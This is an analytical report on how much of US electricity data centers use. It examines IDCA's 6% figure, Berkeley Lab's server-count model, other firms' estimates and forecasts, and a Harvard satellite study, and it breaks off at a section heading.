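# Data centers' 6% share of US electricity and the public opposition to them

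## The 6% claim, its source and how the share is calculated

A data center is a building or room that houses computer servers and their storage, network and cooling equipment. Web search, banking, streaming video and artificial intelligence (AI) run on these servers. Very large sites, known as hyperscale data centers, mostly serve the major cloud and AI companies. Data centers worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. In the United States, communities were growing restless over rising power prices as the midterm elections approached, and many people blamed data centers, according to Axios's *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

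The International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body in Washington, D.C., put data centers' share of US electricity at 6% in its *Global Data Center Report (2026)*. It also claimed that strong opposition tends to begin once data centers use more than 5% of a country's electricity. According to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*, IDCA found that public opposition rises significantly above that level and governments move from incentives to regulation.

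By IDCA's numbers, data centers' share of US electricity is about one percentage point above the 5% line. If IDCA has overestimated their use by a little more than a fifth, the actual share is still below 5%.

### Who IDCA is and when the report appeared

IDCA describes itself as an independent think tank that works with nations on AI policies and "Digital Hubs". *Mehdi Paryavi*, Entrepreneur's author profile of IDCA's founder and chairman, describes the organization as a consortium of policymakers, investors and developers. IDCA also offers commercial services, including AI infrastructure financing, data center audits, strategic advice, training and certification, according to a press release (IDCA, 2025). It works with data center operators, among others. Khazna Data Centers (2025), an operator in Abu Dhabi, announced that IDCA would review its data center design, operations and workforce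 development against IDCA's own standards.

It is not obvious which way these ties would bias the findings. A high estimate makes the sector look large and in need of expert planning, which suits an organization that offers planning advice. Companies that want to build data centers are less likely to welcome a warning about public opposition. IDCA states in its disclaimer that the findings are its own and not necessarily those of its members.

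Accounts of the release date differ. IDCA describes the data center report as a companion to its *Digital Economy Report*, which it released in January 2026. BusinessGreen, a British trade publication, covered the data center report in May. But *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026), published by E&E News on Wednesday, 15 July, describes an IDCA study as "released Wednesday".

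Both accounts seem to rest on the same numbers. Storrow's article also gives the US share as 6%, and the 17% growth in its headline is consistent with the 36% growth over two years in IDCA's report, since two years of 17% growth compound to about 37%. The claim was still circulating in November 2026, but IDCA does not appear to have issued a new edition that month, so the 6% is best treated as an estimate from the spring of 2026.

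### From gigawatts to a percentage

IDCA's underlying US figure is 29.2 gigawatts of power. An electricity share is a ratio of two amounts of energy, so deriving it from IDCA's figure takes a short calculation.

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. Energy is the total amount used over time. A heater that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, the unit on household bills. A facility that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). According to Axios, one gigawatt can supply about 1 million US homes.

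The calculation for the United States is then:

- 29.2 GW × 8,760 hours = 255,792 gigawatt-hours, or about 256 TWh
- 256 TWh ÷ 4,195 TWh = 6.1%

The 4,195 TWh is total US electricity consumption in 2025, a record, which Energy Connects took from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics. EIA's *Use of electricity* rounds it to 4.20 trillion kilowatt-hours. (A billion kilowatt-hours is one terawatt-hour.)

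EIA calculates that total by adding retail sales and direct use. Retail sales, the electricity that customers buy, came to 4,058 TWh in 2025, according to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. Direct use, the electricity that commercial and industrial sites generate and consume themselves, made up the other 3.3% of the total, or about 138 TWh.

Direct use is small, but it matters for data centers because some developers now build gas plants on site to avoid slow grid connections. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of such on-site gas power in the United States by 2030, Energy Connects reported. The table notes to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025) class on-site generation as direct use, together with some transfers from power plants to neighboring facilities. Dividing data center use by retail sales alone therefore counts this electricity in the data centers'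 use but not in the national total.

Some analysts might prefer to divide by generation instead. US utility-scale power plants, those of at least 1 MW, generated 4,429 TWh in 2025. That exceeds consumption mainly because transmission and distribution lines lose some electricity as heat. IDCA's figure of 256 TWh is 5.8% of generation or 6.3% of retail sales.

Timing makes a difference of similar size. IDCA's 2026 report describes what data centers consume "now", while the official total covers 2025. If US data centers were drawing 29.2 GW at the end of 2025, and their use had been growing at the worldwide rate of 17% a year, their average draw over 2025 would have been nearer 27 GW and their share about 5.6%. IDCA's 29.2 GW, or 256 TWh over a year, is 6.0% of the 4,248 TWh that EIA forecast for 2026. EIA has since revised its outlook, and the November *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) put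 2026 generation at 4,539 TWh, which would make the share 5.6%.

So the national total is not the weak point. Every reasonable choice leaves IDCA's share between about 5.6% and 6.3%.

Data centers' own electricity use is harder to estimate because the estimator must first decide what to include. Cooling and losses in power equipment count, since a data center cannot run without them. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment alone. At a PUE of 1.5, a facility uses 50 kilowatt-hours on overhead for every 100 it uses on computing. Whether to include cryptocurrency mining is less clear. EIA mentions it alongside AI when explaining the growth in data center demand, but a researcher could reasonably count it separately. The estimator must also decide whether very small installations, such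 as a few servers in a dentist's office, count as data centers, and IDCA's decision on this has a large effect on its estimate.

### Average draw or capacity?

The calculation above works only if 29.2 GW is the average power that US data centers draw over the year. IDCA writes that data centers "consume" 29.2 GW, but Computer Weekly calls the same number capacity, which is the most power that a site can draw. Capacity is usually well above average draw.

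EIA's figures for power plants show that capacity can be far higher than average output. At the end of 2025, US utility-scale plants had a capacity of about 1,281 GW. Running at full capacity all year, they would have produced about 11,220 TWh. Their actual output was 4,429 TWh, about 39% of that. Treating capacity as average output would therefore overstate US generation by a factor of about 2.5.

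Data centers run more steadily than power plants do. For its long-term projections, EIA assumes that servers draw essentially the same power at every hour of the day, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026). Even if that assumption is correct, a steady load can be below full capacity. A site that draws a constant 50 MW through a 100 MW connection uses half its capacity. Operators often secure power before they have filled a building with servers, and they keep a margin for hot weather and equipment failures.

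If 29.2 GW were capacity, the US share would depend on how much of it data centers use on average:

| Average use of the 29.2 GW | Electricity per year | Share of 2025 US consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 256 TWh | 6.1% |
| 82% | 210 TWh | 5.0% |
| 66% | 169 TWh | 4.0% |
| 50% | 128 TWh | 3.0% |

If the figure were below 82%, the United States would not yet have reached IDCA's 5% threshold, and at 50%, IDCA's headline share would be twice the true share.

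IDCA's own loose wording makes the confusion easy. Its report calls the worldwide total of 67.7 GW a "footprint", a word that could mean either thing. The Mainstream (2025) quoted Paryavi on projected growth in data center "capacity" from around 55 GW.

However, the gigawatt figures appear to be average draw. Storrow reported IDCA's figures as 256 TWh for the US and 74.4 TWh for China. Multiplying the report's 29.2 GW for the US and 8.5 GW for China by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 256 TWh and 74.5 TWh. Whoever made the conversion therefore treated both figures as average draw, with no reduction for unused capacity. IDCA's 6% is also correct only if the US figure is average draw.

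Paryavi's 55 GW figure also supports this reading, despite the word "capacity". Drawing 55 GW for a full year uses about 482 TWh, close to the IEA's estimate, reported by Energy Connects, that data centers worldwide actually use 485 to 500 TWh. If 55 GW were capacity in the strict sense and sites ran at half of it, they would have used about 241 TWh, roughly half the IEA's figure.

IDCA fairly clearly means 29.2 GW as average draw, but the figure may be too high. IDCA gathers information from developers and operators, who often describe their sites by capacity. If it included some of those capacities without reducing them to average draw, the total overstates consumption.

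Other estimates fall on both sides of IDCA's, so they do not settle the question. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, put the current share at 4% to 5% in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026). Canary Media reported that the Energy Institute, a professional body, estimated nearly 313 TWh for 2025. That would be a share of about 7.5%. The Energy Institute's estimate counts somewhat against the capacity reading, because it implies an average draw of almost 36 GW, which would exceed the entire US data center capacity if that capacity were 29.2 GW.

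### What lies behind the 29.2 GW

IDCA briefly describes its research process in the report's executive summary. Its staff scan public reports from bodies such as the IEA, the World Bank, the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union, and from government agencies in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. They also receive what IDCA calls private feedback from government sources, major data center and cloud operators, developers and investors. IDCA also does internal research.

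Readers can check the conversion from gigawatts to a share, which is simple arithmetic using an official US total, and many of the reports IDCA draws on are public. They can't reconstruct the 29.2 GW figure from the summary, however. It lists the types of source IDCA used, but not which source supplied which part of the number, how much weight the private feedback carried, or what IDCA's researchers did when sources disagreed. By contrast, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, names the three companies that supplied its input data.

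IDCA and the IEA both give growth of 17% for 2025 and a share of about 2% of the world's electricity. IDCA may have reached those figures separately, but because it relies on the IEA, it may have taken them partly from there, in which case the match doesn't confirm them.

The margin of error appears to be wide. IDCA raised its estimate for China by "a couple of gigawatts" from its 2025 analyses, to 8.5 GW, and blames poor disclosure by the Chinese government, vendors and utilities. Computer Weekly's account of the report also gives two different shares each for Germany (9.5% and 6.1%) and the United Kingdom (5.8% and 3.6%). The US figure is 6% in both places, but IDCA evidently used more than one set of calculations or definitions.

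IDCA says its US estimate is higher than what it calls traditional ones because it counts the room-sized data centers that small and medium-sized businesses run for themselves. According to IDCA, these rooms are numerous and less efficient than large buildings and campuses.

The argument is sound in principle, because an estimate that covers only large sites will miss the electricity used by servers in office back rooms. These small rooms also tend to have a higher PUE, since few have purpose-built cooling. But hardly anyone measures their electricity use separately, because it usually passes through the same meter as the lights and elevators.

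If small server rooms make up 15% of US data center electricity use (the true portion may well be larger), they account for about 4.4 GW, or 38 TWh a year. Without them, IDCA's share drops from 6.1% to 5.2%, close to the top of EPRI's range, so a difference in what the two organizations count could explain much of the gap. IDCA's case for placing the United States well past 5% therefore depends on the facilities about which the least is known. These rooms are also the least likely to provoke opposition, since a server room inside an existing office needs no rezoning and no new power line.

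IDCA also estimates that "zombie" cloud services use as much as 13% of the electricity consumed by US data centers. These are programs that customers set up on a cloud company's servers and no longer use but never shut down, so they still occupy the machines. IDCA puts the waste at more than 3 GW, which it compares to the output of three nuclear reactors. The full 13% would be 3.8 GW, or about 33 TWh a year, which is 0.8% of all US electricity.

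The 6% includes this electricity, and rightly so, because power stations have to supply it whether or not the machines are doing anything useful. IDCA describes the 13% as a portion of consumption, although Computer Weekly's phrase for it, "unused but still live capacity", might suggest that the machines are standing by without drawing power. If the estimate is right, operators and their customers could bring the US share down to about 5.3% without switching off anything that people use.

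The 13% estimate deserves some caution. Cloud companies run many customers' programs on one server, and an abandoned program that does nothing adds little to the server's draw. The electricity attributed to it depends on how one divides up the power the server would use anyway. IDCA presents the 13% as its own research finding, but its overview does not describe how the researchers measured it.

There is no official count to check these numbers against. In March 2026 EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. It had identified 196 companies with data centers there and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one site. On 27 November the agency proposed an annual national survey starting in 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA stated in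 its notice that no source comprehensively measures data centers' energy consumption.

The survey would go to about 1,400 respondents and cover every site whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. The notice does not state whether companies would have to answer. If they answer, researchers could compare IDCA's estimate with metered use at the larger sites. EIA would not count most of the office server rooms that IDCA says make its figure higher than the others, because they would fall below the 1 MW cutoff.

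## Estimates built from counts of computing equipment and capacity

EIA will have no national survey results before 2027, so researchers estimate data centers' electricity use from what they can already count. Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory count servers and chips, and other analysts count buildings and their power capacity. Most published estimates of data centers' current share of US electricity range from 4% to 7%, but much of that spread comes from analysts choosing different years and definitions. Most estimates for 2025 are between 5% and 6%.

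### How the Berkeley Lab model works

Berkeley Lab uses a bottom-up model in its June 2026 report, which updates its December 2024 report. Smith and colleagues estimate how many machines are switched on, multiply that by the average power each one draws, and add the buildings' overhead power.

They start with shipment data from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. Manufacturers shipped 5.9 million servers in 2024 and just over seven million accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI computing. About 73% of the accelerators were graphics processing units (GPUs), and the rest were custom chips that companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon design for themselves. One server holds several accelerators, so the team uses typical configurations to estimate the number of AI servers, which comes to more than 1.5 million for 2024.

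These shipment numbers are partly estimates. Analysts work out the revenue from chip sales and convert it to units using an average price. For custom chips, IDC has only a worldwide count, and the Berkeley Lab team assigns all of these chips to the United States, although Google also rents out computing time on its chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands. This raises the US total, but nobody has the data to tell by how much.

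The team then works out the installed base, meaning the number of servers in use:

installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments this year − retirements this year

The model retires each year's servers after a fixed number of years, so its count of servers in use depends on the lifetime assumed. Smith and colleagues assume five years for AI servers and 5.7 for conventional ones. If companies bought 1.5 million AI servers every year, 7.5 million would be in use with a five-year life, but only 6 million with a four-year life. Reports of actual lifetimes conflict. Some engineers report AI chips lasting one to three years, while Google claims that some of its eight-year-old chips are still fully used. The model's estimate for 2024 is 30.9 million servers in use, 4.2 million of them with accelerators.

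The next step is to estimate how much power each server draws. A server's rated power is the most it can draw, according to the manufacturer's specifications. In practice it usually draws less. Smith and colleagues therefore estimate its operational power, which it draws while computing, and its idle power, which it draws while switched on but waiting. They weight the two by utilization, a measure of how hard the server works on average over the year:

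average power = (operational power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Take an AI server rated at 10 kW and suppose, for illustration, that it draws 70% of that while computing. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. They also assume that servers answering users' requests, a task known as inference, reach a utilization of 20% by 2030. The server's average is then:

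- Computing: 7 kW × 20% = 1.4 kW
- Idle: 2 kW × 80% = 1.6 kW
- Total: 3.0 kW

This server uses more than half of its electricity while idle. Operators need enough inference servers for the busiest hours, so many are lightly used the rest of the time. Servers that train AI models run more steadily. At the 80% utilization the team assumes for training, the same machine would average 6.0 kW.

If the inference server's idle power and utilization both rise to 30%, computing adds 2.1 kW to the average (7 kW × 30%) and idling adds another 2.1 kW (3 kW × 70%). The total is 4.2 kW, 40% more than before for the same hardware.

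The correct values for idle power and utilization are unclear. Measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory support idle power of 20%, and a hardware architect at a major chip manufacturer agreed. Other industry experts told the team that it could be as high as 50%, because operators may keep servers more active so that they respond faster. For utilization, the team has expert opinion but no verifiable measurements. In its 2024 report, the team assumed 40% utilization for inference, which would put the example server at 4.0 kW. When the team applied the 30% values to its 2030 forecast, total data center electricity use rose by 20.6%, more than from any other single change it tested.

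The last step converts power into energy. The 3.0 kW server uses 26,280 kilowatt-hours in a year (8,760 hours). Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for sites serving AI equipment, so cooling and power losses bring the total to about 30,100 kilowatt-hours. They make the same calculation for conventional servers, storage and network equipment, many of which are in less efficient buildings. The national average PUE was 1.45 in 2024, and overhead made up 31% of all data center electricity.

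### Berkeley Lab's results and IDCA's 256 TWh

The model gives 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. That is the last year for which Smith and colleagues had complete shipment data. They project that consumption grew by 22% in 2025 and will grow by 29% in 2026. Applying those rates to the 2024 figure, and dividing by EIA's consumption total for 2025 and its forecast for 2026, gives:

- 2025: 192 TWh × 1.22 = 234 TWh, or 5.6% of 4,195 TWh
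- 2026: 234 TWh × 1.29 = 302 TWh, or 7.1% of 4,248 TWh

Both figures rely on projections, but the 2025 figure is more reliable because the team had shipment data for the first three quarters of that year. The 2026 figure depends much more on forecasts of manufacturers' shipments.

IDCA's 256 TWh, equivalent to an average draw of 29.2 GW, lies between Berkeley Lab's figures for 2025 and 2026, which are equivalent to about 26.7 GW and 34.5 GW. If growth was smooth, US data centers would have reached IDCA's level in about November 2025, which is consistent with a report from early 2026 on what data centers consume "now".

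The comparison weakens IDCA's argument that small businesses' server rooms explain its higher figure. Smith and colleagues start from server shipments, so their count should also include machines in office back rooms. They still reach a similar level, and they exclude cryptocurrency mining. The later date of IDCA's figure is enough to explain why it is higher than Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh.

According to Berkeley Lab's figures, data centers' share of US electricity passed IDCA's 5% threshold around the end of 2024, more than a year before IDCA published its warning.

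### Why other estimates of the current share differ

EPRI's 4% to 5% is lower than IDCA's 6% mostly because it reflects an earlier year. EPRI published it in February 2026 as the share "today", but the consumption figure in its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) is 177 to 192 TWh for 2024. The top of that range matches Berkeley Lab's estimate for the same year. If consumption then grew by 22%, EPRI's range would be 216 to 234 TWh in 2025, or 5.1% to 5.6%.

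BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimates that data centers use 5.9% of US electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. BloombergNEF's analysts track construction projects and found that installed US data center capacity had topped 47 GW by the end of 2025, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. A 5.9% share would be about 248 TWh a year, which is an average draw of 28 GW, or about 60% of installed capacity.

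Goldman Sachs's model implies a similar total capacity of about 44 GW at the end of 2025. Both figures are far above IDCA's 29.2 GW, which is further evidence that IDCA's number is average draw.

Estimates that start from capacity are weakest when they convert it to actual use. Smith and colleagues estimate that sites use around 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, while Goldman Sachs assumes that data centers use 70% of their capacity. Applied to 47 GW, those percentages give shares of US electricity of 4.9% and 6.9%. The two percentages may refer to slightly different kinds of capacity, since a grid connection usually includes a safety margin, but few operators publish the data that would settle the matter.

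Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts data centers at 4.1% of US peak summer demand in 2025, or 31 GW out of roughly 756 GW. That looks well under IDCA's threshold, but data centers make up more of the annual total than of the peak, because they run fairly steadily through the year while air conditioning raises total demand in summer. Average US consumption over 2025 was only about 479 GW.

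If data centers had drawn 31 GW throughout 2025, they would have used 272 TWh, or 6.5% of US electricity. That is somewhat too high, because 31 GW appears to be the figure for the end of the year, and operators added 8.5 GW of capacity during 2025. Applying the bank's 70% rate to mid-year capacity gives about 245 TWh, a little under 6%.

The IEA's US estimate has to be reconstructed from other figures. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* reports that in 2025 the IEA projected US data center consumption would rise by 130% from its 2024 level to 425 TWh by 2030, which implies about 185 TWh in 2024. The IEA's later review, *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, estimates that US electricity demand grew by 2% in 2025 and that data centers contributed around half of the increase. Their contribution would be about 41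 TWh, which would bring data centers to 226 TWh, or 5.4% of US electricity demand.

The consulting firm McKinsey estimated the share at 5.2% for 2025 and 6.5% for 2026. The law firm White & Case (2025) reproduced these estimates.

| Source | Figure as published | Period it describes | Approximate share of US electricity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 192 TWh, 4.7% | 2024 | 5.6% |
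| EPRI | 177–192 TWh, 4–5% | 2024 | 5.1–5.6% |
| IEA | About half of US demand growth | 2025 | 5.4% |
| McKinsey | 5.2% | 2025 | 5.2% |
| BloombergNEF | 5.9% | "Today" (July 2026) | 5.9% or less |
| Goldman Sachs | 31 GW, 4.1% of summer peak | End of 2025 | Just under 6% |
| IDCA | 29.2 GW, 6% | Early 2026 | About 5.6% |

The last column mixes published and derived figures, and the IDCA entry assumes that the 29.2 GW describes the end of 2025. The sources are also not fully independent. For example, the IEA's method is close to Berkeley Lab's, so similar errors could affect both. Agreement between the counts of chips and the counts of buildings is better evidence because they start from different data, so a duplicate entry in a list of construction projects would not affect the chip count.

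The Energy Institute's 313 TWh remains an outlier, and a difference in date can't explain it because it also refers to 2025. At the other extreme, a Harvard-led study estimated a share of 1.8%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25*, but it covered only 403 hyperscale sites.

### The 7% figure credited to the IEA

Some articles cite the IEA for a higher share, 7%. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* says the IEA "confirmed" the figure in its *Global Energy Review*.

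The IEA probably did not publish the 6% figure. The review's chapter on electricity demand, where such a figure would belong, covers data centers' contribution to growth in US demand but gives no share of US consumption. *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the IEA's forecast for 2026 to 2030, also gives no US share, and neither does *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which summarizes the IEA's 2026 report on AI and energy.

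The 7% figure is also hard to reconcile with what the IEA did publish. In 2025, 7% of US electricity was about 294 TWh. US data centers would have had to add 109 TWh in one year to reach that from the 185 TWh implied for 2024, but the IEA put the increase for the whole world at 70 TWh. The IEA could have revised its 2024 US figure, but the revision would have to be very large.

The 7% figure may have come from Goldman Sachs. Innerloop Wiki (2026), an online digest, attributes it to a note the bank issued in February 2026, before the IEA's review appeared. The digest is weak evidence of what the note contained, but it suggests the figure was already in circulation.

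The 7% figure looks too high for 2025 but plausible for 2026, since Berkeley Lab's growth rates lead to 7.1% for that year. The Deep Dive also reports that the IEA had earlier projected a US share of about 6% by 2026. IDCA lists IEA reports among its sources, so its own 6% figure may be partly based on that projection.

### Comparing the worldwide totals

IDCA's worldwide total is easier to compare with the IEA's estimates, because the IEA also publishes a worldwide total. Drawing 67.7 GW for a full year uses about 593 TWh, which is 22% more than the 485 TWh the IEA estimates data centers used in 2025. IDCA's total is 2.1% of the roughly 28,200 TWh of electricity the world consumed that year, and the IEA's is 1.7%, so both organizations can describe the share as about 2%.

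Timing explains part of the gap between the IEA and IDCA totals. At 17% annual growth, the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025 would have risen to a yearly rate of about 546 TWh by the spring of 2026. IDCA's total is 9% above that. Tom's Hardware reported that the research firm Gartner forecast 565 TWh for all of 2026, so IDCA's total is on the high side even for the year it was published.

Most of IDCA's excess over the IEA is outside the United States. IDCA's US figure is 13% above the 226 TWh derived from the IEA's numbers, while its figure for the rest of the world is 337 TWh, 30% above the IEA's 259 TWh. IDCA's estimate for the United States therefore looks more reliable than its estimates for other countries, which matters because the claimed 5% threshold applies to many countries.

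### Forecasts to 2030 and 2035

Forecasters agree that the US share will rise well above its present level. In Berkeley Lab's central case, data centers use 649 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues vary their assumptions one at a time. Assuming AI servers last four years instead of five lowers the total to 590 TWh. Reducing shipments of AI chips by 15% lowers it to 578 TWh, and the higher idle power and utilization described above raise it to 782 TWh. Combining the extreme values gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

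EPRI bases its scenarios on how many construction projects will be running by 2030. The low scenario includes most projects now under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario includes all projects under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning. The high scenario adds the rest of the advanced plans and raises the share of early ones to 30%. The results range from about 380 to 790 TWh, which EPRI considers broadly consistent with Berkeley Lab's earlier work.

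Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) measures data centers' electricity use against US generation rather than consumption. Rhodium and BloombergNEF look furthest ahead, and BloombergNEF's 2035 figure is the most dramatic.

| Forecaster | US share in 2030 | US share in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) | – |
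| EPRI | 13% (range 9–17%) | – |
| McKinsey | 11.7% | – |
| Rhodium Group | 10% (14% with high growth) | 12% (18% with high growth) |
| BloombergNEF | About 12% | About 20% |

The central estimates of the 2030 share are closer together than the underlying forecasts, because the share also depends on how much electricity everyone else will use. Smith and colleagues divide by a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. By their calculation, that forecast implies that all other consumption will grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030.

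The IEA forecasts a much smaller rise in total US consumption, a little over 420 TWh in five years, with data centers responsible for about half. If consumption outside data centers grows by only about 210 TWh, Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh becomes about 13.5% of the total instead of 11.8%. The IEA used a similar method to Berkeley Lab's but forecast much lower data center consumption, about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about future chip shipments.

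BloombergNEF has changed its forecast the most. In April 2025 it expected US data centers to need roughly 78 GW in 2035. It raised that to 106 GW in December and to 194 GW in July 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) explains that developers had announced another 101 GW of projects since December. Of the 100 largest US projects, 52, totaling 87 GW, belong to companies that have never built a data center.

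### The case for distrusting the forecasts, and the reply

Jonathan Koomey, who has long studied the electricity use of computing, thinks regulators should be wary of such numbers. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026) summarizes a guide for regulators that he wrote with Zachary Schmidt and colleagues, and that his firm produced with GridLab.

They argue that analysts have overestimated the energy use of information technology for decades, often by repeating striking figures without checking them. Demand for computing and the efficiency of future equipment are both hard to predict. They add that forecasts can count one project several times, because a developer that wants one data center may ask several utilities for a connection, and each utility may add the request to its forecast.

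Koomey and colleagues also estimate that all computing, including data centers, used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024. Data centers alone used about 1.5%. The 6% figure is easily confused with IDCA's, which is also 6% but covers only US data centers' share of US electricity.

The point about duplication is well supported. Goldman Sachs describes developers applying in several regions at once and going ahead only at the best site. It found that only about 72% of data centers scheduled to open within a year had opened on time, and it expects 60% of the capacity scheduled for the coming year to do so. London Economics International (2025), a consulting firm, argues that developers' business practices inflate forecasts.

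The effect may be largest in utilities' own projections. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* added up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators had submitted to federal regulators. In 2022 they expected summer peak demand to grow by 24 GW over five years. By 2025 they expected it to grow by 166 GW, with about 90 GW of that linked to data centers. Grid Strategies concluded that utilities and grid operators need to better account for the chance that a project is never finished.

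Koomey's funding is relevant but does not clearly suggest a bias in one direction. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) reports that Nvidia, which sells AI chips, paid for an earlier report that Koomey helped write, and that Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and Berkeley Lab supported Koomey's other projects. Technology companies might welcome reassurance about their electricity use, but a chipmaker gains little from doubts about future demand. The dispute is about data centers' future electricity use rather than their current use. For 2023, the guide uses the 4.4% estimate from Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, which Koomey coauthored.

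The best reply to Koomey and GridLab is that some forecasts don't use connection requests, so duplicate requests can't inflate them. Smith and colleagues base theirs on chips and servers, and their range for 2030 is similar to EPRI's. BloombergNEF made a separate forecast from expected sales of AI chips, and by 2033 it exceeds the capacity its project list supports by 63 GW. BloombergNEF attributes the gap to limits on energy supply. If that is right, power supply will limit data center growth before customer demand does.

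Forecasts have also been too low. Utility Dive reported that installed capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% higher than BloombergNEF had forecast. The consulting firm E3 (2025) points out that if utilities prepare for too much demand, they build equipment nobody needs, but if they prepare for too little, the grid becomes congested and less reliable.

This reply is more convincing for the next two or three years than for 2035. Chip forecasts become unreliable beyond existing orders, which extend only six months to two years ahead. Between the datasets Berkeley Lab used for its 2024 report and for its update, IDC cut some forecasts of 2030 chip shipments by as much as half, although its revenue forecasts rose because buyers were moving to fewer, more powerful chips. Berkeley Lab's new figure for 2024 was also at the low end of the range it had published earlier. The IEA warns that construction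 now depends on outside investors, whose mood can change quickly. A 2035 forecast that has grown about two and a half times in 15 months could easily change a lot again.

The dispute over forecasts makes little difference, though, to whether data centers stay above 5% of US electricity use. EIA expects US consumption of 4,379 TWh in 2027, according to Energy Connects, and 5% of that is 219 TWh. Data centers probably used more than that in 2025, so their share would fall back below 5% only if their consumption shrank.

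## Evidence from satellite images and utility sales

Estimates based on counts of chips and buildings mostly put data centers at 5% to 6% of US electricity use in 2025. In November 2026, a Harvard-led team published a much lower estimate of 1.8% in *Nature Sustainability*. The team counted only 403 hyperscale sites and studied an earlier period, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the others. Because the team estimated each site's use separately, its results can also be compared with utilities' electricity sales in each state. Data centers use a far larger share of electricity in a few states than they do nationally, including nearly a quarter in Oregon.

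### How the team estimated each site's electricity use

Gianluca Guidi, a data scientist at Harvard's school of public health, led the study. The team started with a commercial database of data centers from the research company Baxtel and used satellite images to document the size of the buildings, according to National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers Use as Much Electricity as an Entire State* (2026). The researchers then combined Baxtel's information with their own calculations of size and operating hours to estimate how much electricity each site used in a year. The study covered May 2024 to April 2025.

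Satellite images show whether a building exists and how big it is, which keeps canceled projects off the list. They don't show how many servers are inside or how heavily those servers are used, so the team had to make assumptions about both.

The team converted each site's power capacity into yearly electricity use under several operating scenarios. In the central scenario, the 403 sites together used about 82 TWh (Edwards, 2026, *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, Newsweek). Across all the scenarios, the total ranged from 68 to 99 TWh. If the scenarios differ only in how heavily the sites run, use is about 46% higher in the highest scenario than in the lowest. Goldman Sachs and Berkeley Lab assume average use of 70% and 50% of capacity, respectively, a gap almost as large.

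Some news reports, such as Deccan Chronicle's *US Hyperscale Data Centres Consumed Nearly 100 TWh of Power* (2026), gave only the top of the range. The popular comparison with Michigan also uses the upper estimate, which Rediff's *US Hyperscale Data Centres Consume Electricity Equal To States* (2026) reported approached what Indiana, Michigan or Tennessee uses in a year. The central estimate is closer to Missouri's consumption, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some states* (2026).

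In the central scenario, the average site used about 203 gigawatt-hours, equivalent to a steady draw of 23 MW. Guidi told Wired, in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Just 400 US Data Centers Use More Electricity Than Michigan* (2026), that some campuses now in planning are substantially larger than the study's typical site. A campus drawing one gigawatt would use as much electricity as 43 of the study's average sites.

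The last published estimate of hyperscale sites' consumption was 23 TWh, for 2018. If the two figures are comparable, consumption grew to about 3.6 times its 2018 level in a little over six years, or roughly 22% a year. Berkeley Lab projected the same growth rate for all US data centers in 2025.

The team calculated emissions using Environmental Protection Agency data on the power plants that serve each site's region. About 54% of the electricity came from fossil fuels, mostly natural gas (38%) and coal (15%). Nuclear plants supplied 21% and renewable sources about a quarter. The associated carbon dioxide emissions were 25.7 million metric tons. These figures describe the regional grid, so a site in a coal-heavy region is assigned a coal-heavy mix even if its owner has paid for a solar farm elsewhere.

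The emissions figure is hard to compare with an earlier one from an overlapping team. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) covered 2,132 data centers of all sizes between September 2023 and August 2024. It estimated their emissions at 105 million metric tons, according to Wisconsin Energy Institute's *AI's emissions are about to skyrocket even further*. The new study's numbers imply about 313 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 105 million tons would correspond to 335 TWh, more than even the Energy Institute's unusually high estimate for 2025. The two studies must therefore have used quite different emission rates, so the ratio between their totals is little help in estimating how much electricity the smaller sites use.

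### Why 1.8% and 6% can both be roughly right

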